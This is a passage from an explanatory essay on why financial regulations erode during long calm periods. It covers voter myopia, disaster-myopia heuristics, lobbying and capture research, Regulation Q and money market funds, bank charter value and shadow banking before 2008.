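A banker who was 25 in 1933 turned 65 in 1973, about when large banks began to fail again. The timing is suggestive, but inflation also rose in those years, and the study concerns households choosing investments, not officials choosing rules. The effect also isn't universal. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that people raised in West Germany were more likely to own stocks if they had lived through more economic growth, but did not find this among people raised under communism. People's existing beliefs about markets seem to affect what they learn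 from experience.

Professional lenders may do little better, even though they have statistics as well as memories. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, proposed that banks come to underestimate the risk of rare shocks as time passes since the last one. As Business Standard explains, the hypothesis rests on two rules of thumb. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. This works fairly well for common events such as late payments, but badly for events that happen once in a generation. Under the threshold heuristic, they ignore any risk that seems too small to deserve a manager's attention.

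Together, the two can turn a gradual change in belief into a sudden change in behavior. Suppose a bank's managers plan only for dangers that they think have at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year. As their estimate of the chance of a crisis drifts down from 2.1 percent, they plan a little less for one each year. When the estimate drops below 1 percent, they stop planning for a crisis altogether. The person who forgot the rule in the earlier example ended with an estimate of about 0.7 percent, which is below the managers' cutoff.

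Thakor (2015), in *Lending Booms, Smart Bankers, and Financial Crises*, theorizes that after a long run of profits, banks, their investors and their regulators all overestimate how good bankers are at managing risk and underestimate how lucky they have been. A regulator who believes that the bankers' own skill kept them safe has little reason to keep the safety rules that restrain them.

### What voters reward

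Elected politicians also have to consider whether anyone will thank them for preventing a crisis. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines election results, disaster damage and federal spending for 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. The method removes fixed differences between counties and national swings between elections, so the results depend on how each county's vote changed as its spending changed.

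Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, so the next dollar might prevent less. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

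One possible reason is that nobody can observe the flood damage a levee prevented or the crises a bank rule prevented. Healy and Malhotra mention this explanation but could not test it directly, though they did test several others. Voters gave no credit even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the long wait for results is probably not the main reason. Voters also gave larger projects no more credit than small ones.

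Payments to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Because voters rewarded this shared relief no more than they rewarded prevention, the study is weaker evidence that they dislike prevention as such. The result is still discouraging for financial rules, whose benefits are shared by everyone and hard to see.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. It draws on surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. The researchers also described governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief.

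Survey answers have no consequences for the people giving them, and these respondents had just been told exactly what the governor had done. So Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these measures passed about as often as others. They attribute voters' failure to reward politicians for prevention to the fact that people rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. The two studies are compatible if voters would reward prevention they knew about but usually don't know about any.

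Politicians may add to the problem by misjudging voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicize prevention, so voters keep hearing little about it.

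This research also complicates the idea that rules weaken because memories fade. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, which found that living through a disaster made no clear difference to whether people favored preparedness. Opposition came from people who were uninformed or misinformed about the advantages of preparing. If the same is true of finance, living through a bank run may make people careful with their own savings without making them support capital requirements. They would also need to know what the requirements do, which is the information missing in the example of Views A and B.

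### From public mood to policy

Aizenman, an economist at the University of California, describes a paradox of prudential regulation (rules meant to keep financial firms sound): "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services". The people who pay for the rules can see what they cost, but nobody can identify who would have lost money in a crisis that didn't happen. A long calm therefore leads to under-regulation, which makes the eventual crisis more costly.

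We can use the earlier numbers to show how this argument produces both under- and over-regulation. Suppose that voters accept a capital requirement of 4 percent of assets for each percentage point of yearly crisis risk they perceive, and that they always forget a rule was in force.

| | Perceived yearly risk | Capital requirement voters accept |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with even odds | 2.1% | 8.4% |
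| After 50 quiet years | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| After a crisis in the next year | 3.0% | 12% |

The true danger is constant in this example. If it is 4 percent a year, as in View A, the matching requirement is 16 percent, but voters have let theirs fall to 2.7 percent. If it is 0.2 percent and the crisis was bad luck, the matching requirement is 0.8 percent, but voters now insist on 12 percent. Voters who remembered the rule would have kept the requirement at 8.4 percent throughout the calm.

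Policy can follow a mistaken public, but *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) shows that politicians may also exaggerate the public mood when it is correct, and even when they know better. In the model, this can happen without lobbying, as long as politicians want to be re-elected and voters can't easily tell which politicians understand finance.

In the model, a politician limits the share of their assets that banks may put into risky investments. Suppose banks have $8 of capital for every $100 of assets, and that in a recession the risky investments lose either 20 or 40 percent of their value. The best limit keeps a bank's loss to the $8 that its capital can cover. That limit is 40 percent of assets if the investments lose 20 percent, and 20 percent of assets if they lose 40 percent. Bankers would prefer no limit, since they keep the profits in good years and their own losses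 stop when their capital is gone.

A competent politician knows which loss to expect, while an incompetent one knows only what the public believes. After a long calm the public expects the small loss, so an incompetent politician sets the limit at 40. If the public is right, a competent politician would also like to choose 40, but then voters couldn't tell the two apart, so she sets a looser limit, perhaps 50. An incompetent politician won't copy her because he fears the loss might be 40 percent, which would make a limit of 50 disastrous. Voters understand this, so they take the loose limit as a sign of competence and are more likely to re-elect her. When a recession comes, the bank loses $10 against capital of $8, as she knew it would.

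After a crisis, the same incentive works in the opposite direction. The public now expects the large loss. An incompetent politician sets the limit at 20, and a competent one who knows the public is right sets it even lower. The more extreme the public mood, the further she overshoots. In the model, this can happen even if voters judge the risks correctly, so better public memory alone would not prevent it.

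The model is less convincing for the most dangerous case, in which the public is optimistic and wrong. In the model, a competent politician then tightens the rules during the boom, and voters reward her because an incompetent one would not dare to. The worst crisis comes when an incompetent politician follows public opinion and sets the limit at 40, and the bank loses $16 against its $8 of capital. Signaling isn't needed to explain that result. The model also fits poorly with an episode that Almasi and colleagues describe. Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wanted oversight of privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other price. The administration instead backed a law to keep these contracts out of her agency's reach. Born was an appointed official who didn't face voters, but her warning didn't persuade the politicians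 who did.

The effect of political polarization is also less clear than the paper suggests. In the model, polarization means that voters care more about party and less about competence. Almasi and colleagues argue that it makes overshooting worse. Some polarization is necessary for the signal to work, because otherwise an incompetent politician would copy anything to stay in office. But once the signal works, the paper's equations imply that more polarization shrinks the overshoot, because looking competent wins fewer votes.

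### When the rule really is obsolete

Some old rules do outlive their purpose, and people who say so during a calm are sometimes right. Even Barr says the caps on deposit interest were outdated by the time Congress removed them, and he also criticizes the old limits on branching. But he faults Congress for lifting the caps without adequate safeguards against the risks that banks and savings and loans then took to pay for their more expensive deposits.

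A bad rule can do harm for a long time. Britain's Bubble Act restricted the formation of joint-stock companies, which raise money by selling shares. Parliament passed it in June 1720 during the South Sea Bubble, a speculative boom in shares that collapsed later that year. Almasi and colleagues cite research finding that the Act held back English finance for nearly a century. Parliament repealed it in 1825, at the height of another boom, and a panic followed the same year. The Act may well have deserved repeal, but a boom was a poor time to choose its replacement.

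A quiet record can also be partial evidence that a rule is unnecessary. The example of Views A and B assumed that the rule, if it works, reduces the risk to 0.2 percent a year, but few rules are that effective. If View A is instead that the rule reduces the risk only to 1 percent a year, fifty quiet years have a 61 percent chance under View A and still a 90 percent chance under View B. The record then favors View B by about 1.5 to 1, even for someone who remembers the rule. That is a reason to reexamine the rule, but the ratio is far below the 7 to 1 that results from forgetting the rule.

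A stronger case for repeal would explain what has changed since the rule was written. The danger may have gone, or something else may now guard against it. Deposit insurance, for example, made some older protections against runs less important. But suppose either of two rules is enough to prevent a crisis. Congress can safely repeal one, and the calm continues. If people take that calm as proof that the other rule is unnecessary too, they will repeal the only rule still preventing a crisis.

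## How lobbying and capture work when no crisis is in view

A long period without a crisis can leave voters indifferent to a rule, but someone, usually the industry that bears the rule's costs, still has to draft a bill to weaken it and find the votes.

Suppose a rule costs each of 20 large banks $100 million a year, and repealing it would add $6 billion a year to the country's expected losses from crises. Repeal would save the banks only $2 billion a year. But spread over 130 million households, the $6 billion comes to about $46 each. A bank that could raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would gain an expected $10 million a year, so it could spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead. Hardly any household would study bank rules to protect $46, and one household's letter would make no difference anyway.

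The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large ones, whose members can each leave the work to others. According to ProMarket (2021), this idea became a foundation of the modern theory of regulation.

### What industries want from regulators

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Scholars now call this capture, meaning that a regulator or legislature serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".)

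Stigler lists four favors an industry may seek: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because new firms enter the industry to share it. Two of his examples come from banking. The FDIC had used its power to grant or refuse deposit insurance to cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent. The ban on interest on demand deposits set the rate at zero, a fixed price that banks would have struggled to enforce among themselves.

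Under this theory, then, an industry may not always want deregulation. This helps explain why most bankers accepted the rules of the 1930s for so long, and why looser rules became more attractive once money market funds were taking their depositors.

Stigler's claim was too sweeping. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* notes that it could not explain why regulators made electric utilities charge remote customers the same rate as customers next to the grid. In 1976, Sam Peltzman replied with a model in which politicians weigh the support they can win from producers against the votes they can win from consumers, so neither side gets everything. In such a model, policy shifts towards the industry when voters become less attentive, even if the industry spends no more.

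Rules that protect the public can also protect large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Its high compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the industry, so large banks may dislike such a law less than their lobbying suggests.

### Quiet politics

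The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that business has less influence over an issue the more the public cares about it. He calls bargaining over neglected issues "quiet politics". Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that managers' main advantages there are their capacity to lobby and the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Officials may need that expertise to understand a technical rule, and few outsiders can check what the managers tell them.

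Two studies of lobbying success fit this theory better than a theory in which business always wins. American Affairs describes research by Mark Smith on more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. *When and why does business lose* compares the positions of more than a thousand groups and firms on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business did worse overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when interest groups disagreed little or the European Parliament had a limited role. Both studies would miss many of the small favors that firms obtain in the details of rules, where quiet politics should matter most.

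According to ECGI's *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Dodd-Frank required eleven federal agencies to carry out 243 rulemakings. A voter who supported the law in 2010 could hardly have followed them all, but a large bank could assign staff to each one that affected it.

Quiet politics also has limits. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) observes that populist parties reject the deference to experts that business relies on, and that companies are often divided. When it became clear after the 2008 crisis that the British government would restructure large banks, the banks stopped fighting as a group and each concentrated on its own problems.

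### Why reforms decay after a crisis

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) applies Olson's argument to the years after a crash and describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis angers the public enough that ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organize people who would not organize themselves, and the politicians pass a reform. When public attention moves elsewhere, the industry regains its advantage. Agencies write weaker rules than the law's sponsors expected, enforcement slackens, and eventually legislators cut back the law itself.

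Coffee thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others, are especially vulnerable. Pension funds and unions often speak for investors against the industry, but they may side with it on systemic risk, because limits on risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) adds that nobody could have proposed repealing the rules on mutual funds just after Bernard Madoff's fraud, but that the public does not care about the exact leverage limit for a large bank. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrain bankers' incentive pay. They drafted elaborate rules, but by 2018 they had adopted none.

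Olson's logic alone can't explain when rules erode. Banks were already well organized in 1950 and households were not, yet the main laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century, while Dodd-Frank began to erode within a few years. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, and that after 2008 the industry could promise easier credit in return for looser rules. He also argues that one party can win control of Congress and reverse earlier reforms, while no party controls the European Union, where reform came more slowly but held up better. These explanations are plausible, but Coffee arrived at them after seeing the outcomes.

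James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, places more emphasis on the regulators. He compares American reforms of banking and asset management from 2008 to 2018 and argues that how strict the reforms were depended on what regulators thought regulation was for and how concerned they were about their reputations. If he is right, two agencies facing similar lobbying could write quite different rules.

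Some of the erosion of financial rules may also correct mistakes in them. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, blames the law's costly implementation on its political origins. Coffee concedes that reformers in a hurry can go too far. For example, a 2002 law led to audits of companies' internal controls that were too expensive for small firms, and Congress and regulators soon relaxed the requirement. But he doubts that deregulation stops once it has fixed such mistakes.

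### Campaign money and lobbying on bills

The effect of campaign money on votes is hard to isolate. TIME compared the donations House Democrats received from financial companies with their votes on a provision, reportedly drafted in part by Citibank lobbyists, to roll back part of Dodd-Frank. Members who had received more money were more likely to support it. But donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, so the pattern alone doesn't show that money changed any votes.

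Lobbying records allow a better test, because American law requires lobbyists to report which issues they work on, and many name specific bills. Igan and Mishra (2011), in *Three's Company*, studied 47 bills on financial regulation from 1999 to 2006. They classed 32 as loosening rules on lenders and 15, all attempts to restrict abusive lending, as tightening them. Only five of the 47 bills became law, and all five were loosening bills. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because five bills picked at random from the 47 would all be loosening bills about 13 percent of the time.

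For their main test, Igan and Mishra therefore followed individual legislators. Congress often considered several versions of a similar bill, so they could record whether a legislator switched from opposing deregulation on one version to supporting it on the next, which happened in 6 percent of cases. They then estimated how the chance of a switch varied with three kinds of influence, controlling for changes in each legislator's general views and in support for each type of bill from one Congress to the next.

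| Influence | Comparison | Rise in the chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms' lobbying on the bill | One standard deviation more | 37 percentage points |
| A lobbyist who had worked for the legislator or their committee | At least one, against none | 2.5 percentage points |
| Contributions from the firms' political action committees | One standard deviation more | 0.9 percentage points |

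Igan and Mishra use the logarithm of spending, so one standard deviation more lobbying means spending about 2.8 times as much. An effect of 37 points is hard to take literally when the average is 6 percent. The 32,390 observations contain at most 47 different amounts of lobbying, because the records give spending by bill and not by legislator. Only 10 of the bills reached a recorded vote. For the rest, Igan and Mishra inferred each legislator's position from whether the legislator had sponsored the bill.

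The link between lobbying and switching held up in many checks, though it shrank by almost a third when Igan and Mishra accounted for amendments to the bills. Firms may also lobby hardest on bills that already have a good chance of passing. Igan and Mishra accept that their evidence does not establish whether lobbying caused the switches.

The small figure for campaign contributions covers only political action committees, which could give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, so it doesn't show that campaign money is unimportant. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2017), in *Fifty Shades of Green*, argue that earlier research missed important streams of money. Their analysis of House votes to weaken Dodd-Frank combines contributions to candidates and parties with spending by outside groups.

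In Igan and Mishra's data, financial firms spent an average of $3.9 million lobbying on each bill, while consumer organizations spent about $22,000. Even the consumer groups' lobbying was associated with legislators switching towards deregulation, possibly because some of the bills promised easier mortgages. Both findings fit Coffee's point that rules against systemic risk lack natural defenders.

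### Jobs that move between government and industry

People often move between government and the firms it regulates, a pattern known as the revolving door. In Igan and Mishra's study, the link between lobbying spending and legislators switching positions was nearly twice as strong when the lobbyists had worked for the legislator or their committee. Legislators may be more willing to listen to former colleagues, or those lobbyists may know which arguments will work.

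Igan and Mishra found no sign that legislators go easy on firms that might hire them later. Lobbying was more strongly linked to switching positions among members who had worked in finance before entering Congress, but not among those who went to work in finance afterwards.

Studies of regulators also have mixed results. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over accounting misstatements. Their results suggested that, overall, lawyers who want private jobs enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps because winning cases advertises their skill, but they also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private firms in periods of intense enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators trade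 leniency for jobs. It fits better with the idea that firms pay for knowledge of the rules, which could tempt regulators to make the rules complicated, though not lax.

Lucca and colleagues also found that more regulators leave for the private sector during booms. Agencies can therefore lose experienced staff in good years even if nobody who leaves gave a firm favorable treatment.

### Influence without a deal

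James Kwak, a law professor, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. He argues that they may identify with financiers, look up to them, or know them socially. Such a regulator can be honest and still give bankers' arguments too much weight. The finding about legislators who had worked in finance fits this account, but people who choose financial careers may have favored light regulation to begin with. The theory is also difficult to test because cultural capture is hard to distinguish from persuasion by a good argument.

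Firms can sometimes choose their regulator. An American bank can operate under a state or a national charter, and the charter determines which agencies supervise it. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, differences between the banks can't explain the gap. This is some of the clearest causal evidence about American supervision that the choice of regulator matters, but it doesn't show how many banks choose a regulator for its leniency. Coffee reports that American banks also moved derivatives trades into foreign subsidiaries, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission considered outside its jurisdiction as long as the parent bank did not guarantee the trades.

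Politicians can also weaken supervision through an agency's budget, without voting on any rule. Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found that funding or staffing for financial regulators fell during booms and jumped after crises in the countries with reliable data, including the United States, Japan and Spain. Lobbying is one possible reason, but legislators may also sincerely believe that healthy banks need fewer examiners. Politicians sometimes pressure an agency more directly, as five senators did on behalf of the savings and loan owner Charles Keating.

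### The lenders that lobbied before 2008

Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) asked in *A Fistful of Dollars* whether lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules behaved differently from other lenders. They matched lobbying reports to the loans of almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas.

The lobbying lenders made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income, and the ratio was about 0.15 higher for lobbying lenders, or $9,000 more for someone earning $60,000. In areas where lobbying lenders' share of lending had grown faster, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. When Lehman Brothers failed that September, lobbying lenders' stocks lost an additional 37 percent after adjustment for market movements. These stocks gained 27 percent when the government announced its bailout program, and lobbying lenders were about 7 percentage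 points more likely to receive bailout money.

Two further results suggest that these differences were related to mortgage rules. Lenders that lobbied on other financial subjects did not make larger loans relative to income. When a state passed a law against predatory lending, loan-to-income ratios fell more at lenders that lobbied more, as one would expect if those lenders had been lending more aggressively before.

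Igan and colleagues still warn against concluding that lobbying caused the risky lending, since lenders with riskier businesses may have had more reason to lobby. Comparing lenders that lobbied with those that didn't also can't measure how much damage a looser federal rule did, because the rule applies to every lender. But even if lobbying changed nothing, the findings suggest that legislators heard most from the lenders whose loans would turn out worst.

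### When lobbying is useful

Lobbying can give officials information they need. A bank knows better than a legislator what a rule will cost, and lawmakers can misjudge that cost, as they did with the expensive audits for small companies. Igan and colleagues doubt that a sincere belief in the safety of mortgages fully explains why lenders lobbied before 2008. Optimistic lenders should have wanted to keep their loans, but those that lobbied more sold a growing share of them to investors. The gap in loan-to-income ratios also widened from 2005 to 2007, as signs of trouble in housing were appearing.

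Honest information can mislead if it comes from only one side. A bank benefits from reporting what a capital requirement costs it, but it has little reason to estimate how much the requirement reduces other people's losses in a crisis.

Industries also lobby to keep rules. *The politics of deregulation* describes how regulated firms defended the old system when American politicians set out to deregulate. A rule that limits competition benefits incumbents, so they may resist its repeal for decades. A capital requirement mostly limits risk, so banks have less reason to defend it, except where its fixed costs burden their smaller rivals more.

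Interest groups can even bring about useful deregulation, as they did with the old limits on bank branching. American states lifted these limits at different times from the 1970s to the 1990s. Kroszner and Strahan's *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999) found that the relative strength of the likely winners and losers helped explain the order. The winners were large banks and small firms that relied on bank loans, while the losers were small banks and the insurers that competed with banks. The same factors helped explain how members of Congress voted on branching across state lines. Because states acted at different times, this is better evidence than a single national repeal would provide, though a state's economy may have influenced both the strength of its interest groups and the date of its reform.

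Private interests seem to have driven this reform, yet even Barr criticizes the limits it removed. An industry's lobbying for repeal therefore does not show that the repeal was a mistake. The fight over branching also had organized groups on both sides, so legislators could hear from people who expected to lose. When banks ask for lower capital requirements, the likely losers are taxpayers and the future victims of a crisis, most of whom do not know they have anything at stake.

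## How markets grow around a rule that stays in force

A rule can lose most of its effect without any change to its wording, because prices rise or firms find a legal form that it does not cover. An industry that wants relief from a rule therefore does not always have to win a vote.

The economist Edward Kane described a repeating cycle in which a government writes a rule, firms look for ways around it and lobby against it, and the government eventually writes a new rule, which firms begin to avoid. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), Kane argues that avoidance starts immediately, while the new rule comes after a long delay and often only under the pressure of a crisis. This is partly because bank managers adapt faster than agencies do, and the gap widens when inflation or technology is changing quickly, as Kane argues in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the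 Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981).

A regulator who notices the avoidance can extend the rule to the new activity or reduce the burden on the firms that still obey. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the "Generic" Financial-Services Firm*, describes the deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s as a process in which markets first made the old restrictions ineffective and officials then ratified the change. He therefore thought deregulation had received too much credit in its heyday and too much blame afterwards.

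Political scientists describe a related process, policy drift, in which a policy's results change because it is not updated as circumstances change (Galvin and Hacker, 2020, *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*). One example in *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) is the US minimum wage, which does not rise with prices. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed wage loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years, even if every employer obeys the law. Rules can also drift through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity into a legal form or firm that the rule does not cover. Banking rules often drifted through a combination of inflation and arbitrage.

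### The cap on deposit interest

Regulation Q, which capped the interest banks could pay on savings and time deposits, hardly mattered for thirty years. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) compares the cap with the interest on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. In 1936, bills paid less than 0.25 percent, while banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings. In 1955, bills paid 1.75 percent and the cap was still 2.5 percent. By 1966, bills paid nearly 5 percent, and the Federal Reserve was raising the cap frequently to keep up.

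One of these increases, in late 1965, let large banks draw so much money away from savings and loans that mortgage lending suffered. Congress responded in September 1966 by extending the caps to savings and loans and savings banks, at slightly higher rates so that money would keep flowing into housing. Banks found more ways around the rules. They gave depositors toasters and umbrellas and sold them checking services below cost. Savings banks invented the NOW account, a savings account that paid interest but allowed payments much like checks.

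A more serious challenge came from outside banking. The first money market fund opened in 1972. Such funds passed the market rate on to investors and let them withdraw at any time. They escaped the cap because their investors were legally shareholders and not depositors. FRED's *Money Market Funds; Total Financial Assets, Level* gives the funds' total assets at the end of each year:

| Year | Assets ($ billion) | Year | Assets ($ billion) |
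|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.4 | 1980 | 76.4 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 1981 | 186.3 |
| 1976 | 3.4 | 1982 | 219.9 |
| 1977 | 3.9 | 1983 | 179.5 |
| 1978 | 10.8 | 1984 | 233.6 |
| 1979 | 45.2 | 1985 | 243.8 |

The funds stayed small for several years, then grew 57-fold between 1977 and 1982 as market rates climbed towards their peak. By 1982 their assets equalled a tenth of all bank deposits, according to a paper quoted by Crane Data. The cap was constraining banks more than ever while covering a shrinking share of the country's savings.

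Large banks asked Congress to repeal the caps on deposit interest rates. Many smaller banks and savings and loans opposed repeal because they would have to pay more for deposits. Bank regulators supported repeal, while savings and loan regulators opposed it. An argument about fairness broke the deadlock. Regulators had set looser limits for large deposits, so the caps fell mainly on people with modest savings, and in May 1979 President Carter called them "unfair to the small saver". In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the caps by 1986. In 1982 it let banks and savings and loans offer an account that paid market rates immediately. This was a heavy expense for savings and loans whose income came from old mortgages at low fixed rates.

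Fund assets fell by 18 percent in 1983, probably because savers moved into the new accounts. But the funds, which the cap had encouraged as a workaround, survived its repeal. Their assets passed the 1982 level in 1984 and reached $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025.

These events fit Kane's two stages fairly well, though in 1972, when the funds barely existed, a commission appointed by President Nixon had recommended lifting the caps gradually. Avoidance made repeal urgent, but some officials already thought the rule was bad.

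### Telling neglect from refusal

Congress could instead have brought the funds under bank rules. The remedy depends on whether officials overlooked that option or rejected it. A review date or an automatic adjustment may fix neglect, but it will not do much against opponents who can block the change.

Hacker and his coauthors use the word "drift" only when someone deliberately keeps a rule unchanged. Galvin and Hacker also include "deferred maintenance", where lawmakers leave a rule unchanged because they have other priorities or cannot assemble a majority. They expect both kinds of drift where parties are polarized, many bodies can block a law, and rules do not update automatically. Blocking an update appeals to firms because it is harder for voters to notice than a repeal.

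Investigators can often tell neglect from refusal by reading the documents. Neglect leaves few traces, because either no official with the power to act drafts an update or a draft lapses without organized opposition. When an update was refused, investigators can find a specific proposal, the people who argued against it, and a decision.

Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) describes several such decisions. In 1979 a savings bank asked the Justice Department whether funds that let investors write checks were breaking the 1933 ban on taking deposits outside banks. The department dismissed check-writing as a "formality". In 1981 Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker asked Congress to make the funds hold reserves, as banks had to. The funds' backers and the SEC argued that funds were different enough from banks to be exempt, and Congress declined. The requirement was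 practical, since the Federal Reserve had imposed a temporary version for four months in 1980.

Volcker mainly wanted better control of the money supply, so his defeat did not reflect a decision to accept the risk of runs. An earlier SEC effort came closer to addressing that risk. In 1977 the SEC tried to restrict the accounting that let money market funds keep their shares at exactly $1.00. It granted exemptions after strong industry resistance, and in 1983 it replaced this approach with limits on what the funds could buy.

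The fixed price rewards investors who withdraw first. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and its assets have fallen to $99.60, which still rounds to $1.00 a share. If the holders of 80 shares withdraw $80, the other 20 shares have $19.60 behind them, or 98 cents each. A textbook had described this kind of run by 1978. Yet investors could easily miss the danger, because for decades they saw almost no losses. The firms that sponsored the funds covered the losses, including at about a dozen funds in 1989 and 1990, and only one fund failed before 2008.

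In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, the first money market fund, lost money on debt issued by Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from funds that held similar private debt, and the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans. The SEC then allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. In 2020 this change made matters worse because investors hurried to withdraw their money before funds could use these powers. The SEC largely removed the powers in 2023.

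### What a bank's license was worth

The loss of deposits also reduced banks' license value, which economists usually call charter value. This is the value to a bank's owners of the future profits they would lose if it failed, and it had served as a safeguard that no capital rule mentioned.

Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12. The gamble loses 1 on average. But the owners can lose only their 4, because deposit insurance covers the other 8, so they gain 3 on average. If failure would also cost them a bank license worth 8, they would lose 12 when the gamble fails, and the gamble would lose them 1 on average.

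More generally, let *p* be the chance of winning, *G* the gain, *K* the bank's capital and *V* its license value. If a loss would ruin the bank, its owners profit from the gamble on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)(*K* + *V*).

In this formula, a unit of capital makes a bank as cautious as a unit of license value does. If competition cuts the license value from 8 to 2, the bank needs capital of 10 instead of 4 to be as cautious as before. A capital requirement left at 4 has drifted, because it now produces less caution even though every bank still meets it.

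In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990; working paper 1988) used this idea to explain why deposit insurance worked well for almost fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley followed 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and inferred the value of a bank's license from how far its stock market value exceeded its accounting value. Banks with more valuable licenses held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

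That pattern fits the theory but does not prove it. A bank with good managers and sound loans would also have a high share price and cheap funding, whether or not its owners feared losing their license. Later tests on other banks have had mixed results. Competition can also have opposing effects on a bank's risk. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins make failure more likely. A bank may respond by choosing safer loans, but it is still less stable overall.

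Gary Gorton's *Slapped in the Face by the Invisible Hand* (2009) applies the same idea to a longer history. He dates the quiet period from 1934 to 2007, because the bank failures of the 1980s, though expensive, did not set off a general panic among depositors. In his account, money market funds and the bond market took business from banks, and bank licenses lost much of their value. Banks therefore moved more of their lending into markets that deposit insurance and the old rules did not cover. If he is right, keeping the old rules would not have prevented a panic for long.

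### Banking outside the banks before 2008

Much of this business went through what people now call shadow banking, which funds long-term loans with short-term borrowing outside the rules for deposits. Banks often set up separate companies to hold loans, and these companies paid for the loans by selling short-term IOUs called commercial paper. A bank that had to hold $8 of capital against $100 of loans could avoid most of that requirement by moving the loans into such a company.

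The risk often stayed with the bank, which had promised to lend to the company if investors stopped buying its paper. Regulators knew about these promises, and in 2004 American bank agencies deliberately set the capital requirement for most short-term ones at a tenth of the normal level, or about 80 cents per $100. Barr notes that the main buyers of the paper were money market funds. These funds had provided a way around the cap on deposit interest, and they were now financing a way around the capital rules.

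Firms also borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, which is in effect a secured loan. The lender protects itself by lending less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the "haircut". With a haircut of 2 percent, a firm can hold $100 of mortgage securities with $2 of its own money. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $2 supports only $20 of securities, and the firm must find more money or sell the other $80. Gorton argues that when lenders raised haircuts or refused to renew loans in 2007 and 2008, it was a bank run, much like depositors lining up for cash in earlier panics.

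### Derivatives and the 2004 capital rule

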